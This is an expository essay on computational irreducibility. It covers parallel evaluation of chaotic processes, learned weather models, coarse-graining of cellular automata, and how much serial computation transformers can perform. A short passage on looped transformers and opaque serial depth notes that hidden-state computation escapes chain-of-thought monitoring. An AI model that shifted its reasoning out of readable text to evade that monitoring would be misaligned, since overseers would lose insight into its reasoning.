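Although chaos and irreducibility are different properties, chaos does defeat one general method of saving serial steps. In this method, a parallel computer guesses every state of a run at once and then corrects the guesses. Two research groups published the modern version in 2023 under the names DEER and DeepPCR. For a run of T steps, it works as follows:

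1. Guess all the states from s₁ to s_T.
2. Apply the rule to each guessed state and measure how far the result is from the next guess. Separate processors can calculate all T of these mismatches at the same time.
3. Near each guess, replace the rule with a straight-line approximation. Each correction then equals the slope at that point times the previous correction, minus the mismatch.
4. Solve for all the corrections together, apply them, and repeat from the second step until the mismatches vanish.

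The fourth step takes only about log T parallel rounds because linear rules can be combined. For example, adding 5 per cent to a balance and then depositing $100, two years in a row, is the same as multiplying the balance by 1.1025 and adding $205. Processors can therefore combine the years in pairs, just as they add a long list of numbers.

The starting state is known, so s₁ is correct after the first pass, s₂ by the second, and the whole run after at most T passes. If the method needs close to T passes, it is slower than running the process in order.

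Gonzalez and colleagues connect the number of passes to the Lyapunov exponent. The method uses only the mismatches, so it works well if small mismatches mean small errors, which may not be true in a chaotic process. If the guess for s₁ is slightly wrong and every later guess follows the rule exactly, the total mismatch is tiny, but the error grows exponentially along the run and the final state may be completely wrong.

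Their theorem gives bounds on a quantity √μ, which is roughly the smallest mismatch that an error of size one can produce:

(1/a) · (e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min(1/(b·e^(λ(T−1))), 1)

The constants a and b allow for temporary departures from the average rate of growth. If λ is negative, the lower bound stays above (1 − e^λ)/a no matter how long the run is. If λ is positive, the upper bound shrinks exponentially with T. With λ = ln 2, T = 100 and b = 1, that bound is about 10⁻³⁰, far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

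For negative λ, Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the whole run takes time of order (log T)², with about log T passes of about log T rounds each. Their proof requires more than a negative λ. They prove the result for DEER alone when every step shrinks every disturbance to less than about a third of its size. For weaker contraction, they first use a simpler method to get close to the answer, then switch to DEER, and they assume that the initial mismatch grows no faster than a power of T.

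### Tests of parallel evaluation

The researchers first tested the theory on recurrent neural networks, which repeatedly apply the same layer to their own state. Each network had 100 state variables and random weights, and changing the scale of the weights moved λ from negative to positive. In runs of 1,000 steps, the number of passes DEER needed rose sharply as λ crossed zero. On one graphics processor, DEER was about 10 times faster than computing the steps in order when λ was negative, and 10 to 100 times slower when it was positive.

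On one chaotic network, DEER finished with a total mismatch of zero, to within the computer's precision, but its answer visibly diverged from the true run after about 300 steps.

A second test used nine standard chaotic systems, each run for 30,000 steps. The researchers also built an "observer" for each one, which is a copy that receives measurements from the original system and uses them to correct itself. The observers had negative exponents, and DEER needed at most 14 passes for any of them. Results for four of the systems were:

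| System | λ of the system | Passes for the system | Passes for its observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | 14 |
| Thomas | 0.01 | 12,747 | 7 |
| Kawczynski-Strizhak | 0.01 | 29,396 | 2 |

The sign of λ distinguishes the systems from their observers, but its size does not explain why some systems need more passes than others. Chua's circuit has a slightly larger λ than the Kawczynski-Strizhak system but needed about one-fortieth as many passes. An observer can help reconstruct the past quickly, but it cannot forecast, because it needs measurements from the period it covers.

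A negative exponent does not guarantee a faster result. Gonzalez's dissertation describes a small recurrent network trained to produce a noisy sine wave for 10,000 steps. DEER converged quickly on the untrained network. On the trained network, it needed 4,449 passes and took 1,255 milliseconds, while running the network step by step took 96 milliseconds. The best parallel alternative, which damps unstable corrections, took 221 milliseconds.

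### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns methods that work by reducing mismatches, so it does not show that chaotic processes need many serial steps. The logistic map, for example, has a shortcut of a different kind. Even for methods that reduce mismatches, a positive exponent is not always an obstacle. DEER solves any linear process in one pass because its straight-line approximation is exact, and this includes the savings account, which has a positive exponent.

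The theorem also has little bearing on digital computers, even though they resist small disturbances. Its main assumption is that disturbances shrink at the average rate, apart from a constant factor, whatever states the process passes through. Under this assumption, if λ is negative, runs from any two starting states must converge. A memory cell that can hold either 0 or 1 violates the assumption, because a run that starts at 0 and one that starts at 1 must stay apart. Gonzalez and colleagues do not make this objection, which is an inference from their assumption.

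The paper does discuss weaker versions of the assumption, and one of its experiments resembles a noisy memory cell. In the simulation, a particle is pushed at random around a landscape with two wells. Disturbances shrink inside each well and grow on the ridge between them, but the average exponent is −0.0145, so they shrink overall. In 20 trials of 10,000 steps, DEER never needed more than about 35 passes, which shows that it can converge quickly even when the strict assumption fails.

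A computer running an arbitrary program is likely to be much harder. Its gates restore voltages so strongly that the slopes in the third step of the method are close to zero. Each pass then does little more than apply the rule once to every guessed state. If an early bit is wrong, the correct value moves forward by only one step per pass, so the method may need all T passes. This is again an inference, but it fits the results on P-completeness, which make a fast parallel method for every program unlikely.

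### Time steps in weather models

Weather forecasters have to deal with imperfect measurements and long computations. A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how conditions in each cell change over short time steps. The main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has cells about 9 kilometres wide and steps of seven and a half minutes. The steps have to be short because the numerical method becomes inaccurate or unstable if air or waves cross too many cells in one step.

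Learned weather models take far longer time steps than physics-based models do. Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, then uses its prediction as input for the next step. Huawei's Pangu-Weather includes a network that advances the forecast 24 hours at a time.

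| Model | Length of step | Steps in a ten-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | 7.5 minutes | 1,920 |
| GraphCast | 6 hours | 40 |
| Pangu-Weather (longest step) | 24 hours | 10 |

These step counts are only a rough guide to serial depth, because every step contains many operations in sequence. GraphCast's main component has 16 layers, so a ten-day forecast of 40 steps passes through 640 layers, plus those that encode and decode each state. Each step of a physical model also requires several calculations in sequence.

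The longer steps have not made forecasts worse by standard measures. In 2023 GraphCast's developers reported that it was more accurate than ECMWF's physical model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally. AIFS also uses six-hour steps, and ECMWF reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physical models on some measures. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration began operating a system based on GraphCast in December 2025.

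Learned models do not refute the idea that the atmosphere is irreducible. They still need twice as many steps for a forecast twice as long, so they save only a constant factor, like the table that advances Rule 30 ten steps at a time. They also give approximate answers, whereas Zwirn's definition of irreducibility concerns exact ones. And their training data comes partly from a physical model that had already computed the short steps.

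Chaos makes much longer jumps harder to learn. A graph of the logistic map has one peak after one step and 512 after ten, and a network that jumped ten steps at once would have to reproduce all 512.

### The two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the idea that weather forecasts cannot extend beyond about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. More capable AI systems would face the same kind of limit unless they had better measurements. However, averages such as a region's climate can remain predictable for much longer.

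If errors always doubled every five days, a tenfold improvement in measurement would add about 17 days to the forecast horizon. The gain appears to be much smaller. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that such an improvement would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days in total.

One reason is that small-scale errors, such as those in individual storm clouds, grow faster than large-scale ones. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that this could make the forecast horizon finite however good the measurements were, which is the strongest form of the butterfly effect. Suppose, for example, that errors take four days to spread from features 500 kilometres wide to features 1,000 kilometres wide, two days from 250 to 500, one day from 125 to 250, and so on. They would then reach the 1,000-kilometre scale in less than eight days, however small the scale at which they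 began.

Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out important atmospheric processes, and newer estimates of the limit are somewhat longer. In simulations detailed enough to represent large storm clouds, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts can have some skill for about 23 days.

### Forecast skill beyond 30 days

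Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test whether some starting state would have produced a good forecast much further ahead. They began with the ERA5 estimate of the atmosphere at a particular time, ran the forecast, and compared it with what happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, changed the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process. They fitted only two days of weather at first, then extended this period in stages.

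They adjusted the starting states for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. This reduced the squared error after ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the smallest reduction was 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts were, on average, about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts after five. Those forecasts met a common standard for useful skill for 27.5 days and showed some measurable skill for 33.

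The extra precision was necessary because longer runs require finer adjustments to the starting state, as in the logistic map. But these runs were not real forecasts, because the method works only when the weather it reproduces is already known. Nobody knows how to find such starting states in advance.

It is also unclear whether the adjusted states are closer to the true atmosphere, or whether they might contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own. To test this, the researchers started Pangu-Weather from the same states. Its forecasts improved too, but the average error reduction peaked at only 21 per cent, on the fourth day. Much of the original gain was therefore specific to GraphCast.

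In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error about as much as adjusting the starting state had, and so did various mixtures of the two. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the starting state or the model caused the error.

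The researchers then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. Changes that improve both models' forecasts are more likely to be real corrections to the starting state, although both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its errors.

### The butterfly effect in learned models

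These experiments can reveal the true limit on forecasting the atmosphere only if small errors grow as fast in learned models as they do in the atmosphere. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023 by making very small changes to Pangu-Weather's starting states. Such changes grow very quickly at first in physical models, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. Anyone relying on its results would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the changes were as large as the errors in present-day measurements, Pangu-Weather's results broadly agreed with those of physical models.

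In the 2025 experiments, GraphCast's remaining errors did grow faster at first, with a doubling time of about a day between six and 24 hours into the forecast. The doubling time then settled at 5.8 days. Vonich and Hakim caution that this slower rate reflects the model and their fitting method as well as the atmosphere. The version they used also has grid cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it cannot represent the storm clouds where errors grow fastest. They limit their conclusions to large-scale weather patterns.

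Vonich and Hakim's later paper gives a possible reason for Selz and Craig's result. They say that learned weather models strongly remove noise, and that a model may damp small-scale changes to the starting state during its first step. They had to add a penalty to stop such changes from accumulating unnoticed in the adjusted states.

Damping of this kind does little harm to an ordinary forecast, because today's measurement errors are much larger than the changes it removes. But it makes 30-day skill inside a learned model weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead.

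## Approximate and statistical questions about irreducible processes

A cubic metre of air contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the pressure of the air follows a short formula, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. We can use it to calculate, without tracking individual molecules, that warming a sealed tank from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by 10 per cent.

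The term "irreducible" describes a question about a process more accurately than the process itself. Finding less than the exact, complete state may take far less work, but only if the omitted information does not affect the answer.

### Coarse-graining an automaton

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that drops information. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grainings of the 256 elementary cellular automata. They published a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

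Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells. A projection P turns each block into a single cell, for example by making it black if the whole block is black and white otherwise. The coarse-graining works if there is a rule g that predicts the projected row without any other information:

P(fᴺ(s)) = g(P(s)) for every starting row s

Here f is the original rule and fᴺ means N steps of it. Running the automaton for N steps and then projecting must give the same row as projecting first and then taking one step of g. If two starting rows have the same projection but lead to different projected rows N steps later, no rule g can reproduce both results.

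The projected row has 1/N as many cells and needs 1/N as many steps, so simulating it takes about N² times fewer cell updates. For a fixed N, this is only a constant-factor speedup. Coarse-graining provides a real shortcut only if g is itself easy to predict.

### From Rule 146 to Rule 128

Rule 146 makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and from a random row it produces a disordered pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The coarse rule for these blocks is Rule 128, which makes a block black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

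We can check this by hand. For three adjacent cells to turn black, the row above must contain three overlapping patterns from the list 001, 100 and 111. The pattern after 001 must begin with 01, and none on the list does. The pattern after 100 must be 001, which nothing on the list can follow. All three patterns must therefore be 111, so three black cells in a row can come only from five. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start, as Rule 128 requires.

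This gives a shortcut. A solid black stretch loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new stretch of three or more black cells ever forms. A stretch of 3,000 cells will therefore shrink to 1,000 cells in 1,000 steps.

The projection treats seven of the eight possible blocks as white, so it can't distinguish 000 from 101. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one small segment with another that also counts as white, the difference spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the projected row did not change.

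The coarse forecast is exact, but it is not very informative for a random starting row. One block in 8 is black at the start, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. The disordered pattern continues inside the blocks that the projection maps to white.

Other projections keep information that people are more likely to want. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. A projection that counts the cars in each pair of cells gives a three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

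### Which rules can be simplified

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each that swap left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 154 produces only periodic or nested patterns, so the method can fail even on a rule whose behavior isn't complex. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these 16 rules only because they lacked computing power.

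Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search to blocks of up to seven cells in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to project blocks of seven cells onto two colours, too many to try one by one. Their program assigns a colour to one block pattern at a time and abandons a partial projection as soon as it breaks the condition, which allowed an ordinary laptop to check every pair of elementary rules. The search found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for the 16 exceptions. Whether larger blocks would work for them remains open.

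The figure of 240 overstates how predictable the automata are. Rule 110, for example, can be coarse-grained to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This is possible because Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. If P makes that pattern black and every other five-cell block white, the projected row is entirely white from the first coarse step onwards. This predicts only that 01010 will not appear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial. Song and Grochow point out that every coarse-graining to Rule 0 similarly depends on a pattern that the automaton cannot produce.

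Rule 110 also has coarse-grainings that merge patterns whose differences have no lasting effect. With blocks of 12 cells, this merging removes 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns. But the coarse-grained automaton keeps all of Rule 110's long-run behaviour, so that behaviour is no easier to predict.

A better example is a 14-colour universal automaton, one that can carry out any computation, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. They left part of the rule table unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells keep their present colour in the unspecified cases, and then found a projection onto four colours in which no cell ever changes. The projection identifies three kinds of permanent structure in the automaton.

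### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram had already noted in *A New Kind of Science* that many irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, parts or aspects of their behaviour that have shortcuts. The regular diagonals near the edges of Rule 30's pattern are an example. He regarded these shortcuts as superficial because they leave most of the behaviour as hard to predict as before.

Israeli and Goldenfeld measured one such saving in Rule 110. A look-up table that advances blocks of 21 cells by 21 steps would need an entry for each of the 2⁶³ possible patterns of three blocks. After the first 21 steps, many blocks can no longer occur, and a table without them is about 3 per cent as large, which is still almost 3 × 10¹⁷ entries. The saving grows with block size, and they suggest that it should not be called "superficial" if it eventually approached 100 per cent.

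### Long-run averages

Questions about averages can also be easy to answer. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) gives the example of forecasters who may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for 1 September next year. Wednesday's rain is a matter of weather and depends on the present state of the atmosphere, whereas the temperature range is a matter of climate and would be the same for almost any present state.

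The long-run average behavior of the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x), can be calculated exactly. By the earlier formula, x = sin²(πu), and each step moves the binary digits of u one place to the left. For almost every starting value, those digits behave like fair coin tosses, so in the long run u spends equal time in equal parts of the range from 0 to 1. Since x is below 0.25 when u is below 1/6 or above 5/6, x spends one third of its time below 0.25, even though measuring the starting value to three decimal places gives no information about the value after 1,000 steps. Some starting values are exceptions, such as 0.75, which never changes, but a randomly chosen starting value has zero probability of being one of them.

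Some long-run averages are harder to find. In *How to lose at Monte Carlo*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2019) studied the more general map ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed number. They proved that for certain rare values of a, almost every starting value leads to the same long-run distribution, but no program can calculate that distribution to any desired accuracy, even if it can look up any number of digits of a. For these values, the process divides its time among infinitely many repeating cycles, and Rojas and Yampolsky chose the shares so that every program gets the distribution wrong.

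Many other proofs of this kind build a computer into the process. A number with infinitely many digits can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Calculating a long-run feature of the process can then require solving the halting problem.

### Why noise can help

Braverman and colleagues proved that a small amount of noise removes this obstacle. They considered processes whose states stay within a bounded region and added a random disturbance of size up to ε after every step. The long-run distributions are then computable for almost every ε. If the noise follows a bell curve, there is only one such distribution. For suitably well-behaved rules, the time to calculate it grows only as a power of the number of digits required.

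Noise helps because it erases the fine digits of the state, which could otherwise serve as memory. If the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the noise is about 0.001 in size, only about a thousand states can be reliably told apart. That is about ten bits of memory, far too little for an arbitrary computation.

With so few states, finding the averages doesn't require a long simulation. Suppose a process has two states, A and B, and at each step it moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so 0.1 times the share of time in A equals 0.3 times the share in B. The process therefore spends three quarters of its time in A. For a thousand states, the same reasoning gives a thousand linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. The actual proof also has to control the error from treating a continuous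 range as a finite list of states.

Noise makes long-run averages easier to calculate, even though it makes the next state harder to predict. But calculating these averages may be impractical even when they are computable. A system with M bits of reliable memory has 2ᴹ distinguishable states, and Braverman and colleagues conjecture that such a system is in general as powerful as a computer with that much memory. An ordinary laptop has billions of bits, so it has far too many states to list. The theorems do not cover a computer that can keep adding storage, because its state has no fixed number of dimensions.

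### The argument that irreducibility allows useful prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest standards. His targets are philosophers who call a phenomenon emergent if only simulation can reveal it. He considers several ways to define irreducibility and finds that each leaves room for prediction:

- If irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it rules out one method that works for every case, but not methods that work for many cases.
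- If it means that no program has a better growth rate, as in Zwirn's definition, it guarantees nothing about short runs, where constant factors can decide which program is faster.
- If it means that an exact solution takes too long, an approximate one may still be quick.

He adds that scientists rarely treat predictions as simply right or wrong. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. In the version he uses, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Suppose two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten. One always claims to be 60 per cent sure and scores 0.48, while the other always claims 90 per cent and scores 0.66.

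Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that the philosophers face a dilemma. If prediction has to be perfect, everything in nature is unpredictable, including the orbits of the planets. If prediction can be imperfect, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a phenomenon is unpredictable.

Didier Sornette, who studies financial crises, goes further in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), arguing that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables and control parameters". His example is a gas, which looks hopelessly complex to someone following its molecules but simple to someone measuring its pressure and temperature. In finance, he recommends looking for signs that a market is becoming unstable instead of trying to forecast exact outcomes.

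### Coarse questions that depend on every detail

Both arguments show that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but not that the feature someone asks about will be one of them. A forecaster who always gives a probability of 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.5. Nobody knows a fast method that reliably improves on this score when predicting the colour of Rule 30's centre cell after a large number of steps, so accepting probabilistic forecasts instead of exact answers does not currently help with that question.

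Tabatabaei Ghomi also claims that an automaton stops being irreducible under a coarse-grained view, however we define irreducibility. But his example, the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, predicts only that one pattern will not appear, and nobody has found any coarse-graining of Rule 30.

The best reply to both authors is that a question can have a very simple answer and still depend on every detail of the process. For example, whether all activity in a universal automaton will eventually die out is a single fact about the whole grid, but Israeli and Goldenfeld note that the question is equivalent to the halting problem. No choice of variables can make it decidable, because Turing's proof covers every possible program.

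Deciding whether a signal reaches a given cell within a fixed number of steps can be just as demanding. In Moore's three-dimensional majority-vote automaton, whether a chosen cell turns black can depend on an entire circuit, so predicting it is P-complete.

Predicting which of two outcomes will occur more often can be much harder than estimating the share of each. Anyone who assumed that the first billion entries in Rule 30's centre column behave like coin tosses could have predicted that black's share would be very close to 50 per cent, but not that black would be slightly ahead.

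Better variables often help by replacing the original question with an easier one. An engineer can use a tank's pressure to predict whether it will burst, but not to find the position of a particular molecule. Similarly, an investor may find signs of instability more useful than a failed attempt to predict the day of a crash, although those signs do not identify the day.

### Changing one detail

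A practical test is to change one fine detail of the state and see whether the answer changes. If it does, no description that leaves out that detail can always give the right answer, because it would treat the two states as the same.

| Question | Detail to change | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pressure in the tank? | Position of one molecule | Not measurably |
| How long will this black stretch be in Rule 146? | One cell well away from the stretch | No |
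| Who wins an election with a 20-point lead? | One vote | No |
| Who wins an election with a one-vote lead? | One vote | It can |
| What colour is Rule 30's centre cell after 1,000 steps? | One nearby cell in the starting row | Often |

The two election questions have the same form, so their wording alone does not show whether a coarse description will be enough. The test has to start from the actual state or a plausible candidate for it. It also usually requires running the process, so it is most useful on shorter runs or past cases that resemble the one in question. A tester should try many different changes, because finding one harmless change is little evidence that the others are harmless.

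A process can be reducible even if changing one starting cell changes the answer. In Rule 90, a cell's colour after 1,000 steps depends on 64 starting cells, and flipping any one of them reverses it, yet the rule has a shortcut. The reversal shows only that any shortcut must use those 64 cells.

An answer that stays the same when one bit is flipped does not guarantee a shortcut either. Some computers store every bit three times and use the majority value, so flipping a single copy never affects the result, however long the computation is. A proper test of such a machine would have to flip all three copies.

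## How neural networks handle questions that need many steps

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each prediction, an ordinary transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers. A network with 100 layers uses all 100 whether it is completing "The capital of France is" or "After 1,000 steps, the centre cell of Rule 30 is". If an answer needs a longer chain of calculations than the layers can perform in one pass, the extra steps have to happen outside that pass.

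### The depth of one pass

Each layer holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. An operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, then a small network processes each vector separately. This happens for all tokens at once, so a longer text adds a lot of computation but very few steps that must run one after another.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used this structure to prove that a transformer can compute in one pass only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can also compute. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, counts how many are 1, and compares the count with a set number. Circuits of these gates can add a list of numbers in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is. Attention consists largely of addition, so each transformer layer takes a constant number of rounds, and because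 the number of layers is fixed, the total is constant too. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates.

The proof assumes that a network reading n tokens stores each number using on the order of log n bits. For a million tokens, log n is about 20, which is enough to record a position in the text but not the text itself. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation allowed infinitely precise numbers, which can store unlimited information. Real networks use a fixed precision, such as 16 or 32 bits.

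TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. If P and NC differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve a P-complete problem in one pass for inputs of every length. Fixed-depth transformers probably can't solve some problems inside NC in one pass either. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input lists n swaps of two cups. Parallel processors can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, until they find the ball after about log n rounds. Theorists believe no constant number of rounds is enough.

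These limits apply to inputs that keep growing, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that short inputs may be easy. A network with 100 layers could follow 20 swaps by using a few layers for each one. It could also store answers in its weights, like the look-up table for Rule 30, but that table grows quickly, from about two million entries for ten steps to about two trillion for twenty.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the depth of particular networks, which the theorem does not give. It measures depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters,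 but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector, S is the number of tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the vectors roughly quadruples the work in most of the network but raises the depth only to 5,400, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Most of these operations are used to add up long lists of numbers, so a network with a depth of 5,160 cannot necessarily run an automaton for 5,160 steps.

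### Ways to add depth

A language model can add depth by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer when the model predicts the next one. If a 60-layer network writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of calculations can pass through 60,000 layers.

How much this helps depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the input length, n. Merrill and Sabharwal studied the first few cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits them with the result for polynomial growth, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the unlimited case.

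| Written tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| On the order of log n | Only problems solvable with memory of order log n |
| On the order of n | Any task that needs one reading and a fixed amount of memory, such as following the five cups, and possibly more |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

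The proofs typically have the transformer imitate a Turing machine one step at a time, recording the machine's state and tape in the text it generates. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

A network can also gain depth by reusing its layers. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so two passes through 60 layers give about the same depth as 120 separate layers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the extra computation happens in hidden states, as it does in ordinary layers. Nobody can read those states as text, which concerns researchers who monitor models by reading their chains of thought.

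Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reuses layers in this way. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, any looping in Astra has added limited depth per token. Looping could escape the limit of TC⁰ only if the number of loops grew with the size of the problem.

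Recurrent networks also avoid the limit, by processing tokens in order and carrying a state from each token to the next, so their depth grows with the length of the text. Some experimental models reason by feeding their final vectors back into the first layer instead of writing tokens, and each repetition adds the depth of a whole pass.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues extend these results to machine learning in general with their Serial Scaling Hypothesis. It holds that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, making decisions and modelling changing systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, the class NC described in terms of threshold circuits, and they assume that P contains such problems.

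A multilayer perceptron is a plain stack of layers, and a state-space model is a network designed to process long sequences with little computation.

| Method | Runs in parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a multilayer perceptron, transformer or state-space model | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Repeated layers | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
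| Diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network | No | No |

The last row comes from a new theorem about diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it gradually, often over hundreds of steps, so it appears to compute serially. Liu and colleagues prove that if such a model is built on a TC⁰ network and can solve a problem with high probability given unlimited steps, the problem is in TC⁰.

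The proof relies on an earlier result that the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to d/T, where d is roughly the number of independent ways the output can vary. For a yes-or-no answer, d stays the same however long the question is, so some fixed number of steps brings the error low enough for questions of every length. A fixed number of constant-depth passes still has constant depth. The theorem does not apply if d grows with the problem, so it leaves open whether a diffusion model could gain depth by writing out a long solution. It also does not cover models that are poorly trained or trained for a different objective.

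Experiments by other groups fit the hypothesis. In a task controlling a simulated humanoid, a network with eight layers of width 256 outperformed one with four layers of width 4,096. On four mathematics benchmarks, long chains of thought scored higher than a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. These results show that depth helped, but not that the tasks were inherently serial.

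Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns only the worst case and that a parallel method may give an approximate answer good enough for practical use. Their claim that Rule 110 allows no shortcuts is too strong, because P-completeness does not rule out large partial speed-ups.

### Networks trained on automata

Researchers have tested neural networks on cellular automata because each question covers a known number of steps. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) first set the weights of a small network by hand so that it predicted the Game of Life perfectly n steps ahead. This network needed 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights. They then trained networks of the same design from random starting weights, each on a million random 32 × 32 boards.

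Only about 5 per cent of 64 such networks learned the rule for one step, and none learned it for two or more. Wider networks did better. More than half learned one step with three times the minimum number of filters (the units that scan the board), and more than half learned two steps with four times the minimum. For three, four or five steps, even 24 times the minimum was not enough for reliable learning.

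These networks had enough layers for the task, so training was the obstacle. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), minimal networks likewise never learned to predict three or more steps. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that learning becomes much easier with a different activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. However, the paper covers only one step.

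In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram tested whether a larger network could find shortcuts for an automaton whose patterns mix simple and complex regions. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters. He trained it on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, to predict the bottom half of a pattern from the top half. Its predictions were mostly right in simple regions, but in complex regions they usually matched the pattern only roughly. More training helped, though Wolfram expected little further improvement. The errors could reflect too few examples or too small a network, so they are weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

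*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) measured more directly how prediction depends on the number of steps. Each automaton had a row of 20 cells, and a cell's next value depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. A four-layer transformer received ten successive rows and had to predict a later one. The test used rules that had not appeared in training.

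The network predicted 96 per cent of cells correctly in the next row, 80 per cent when it had to skip one row, and less than 75 per cent when it had to skip two or three. When Burtsev gave it the rule as part of the input, accuracy was nearly perfect when it skipped at most one row, but still fell to about 75 per cent when it skipped two or three.

Adding layers allowed the network to look further ahead:

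| Steps ahead | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 |

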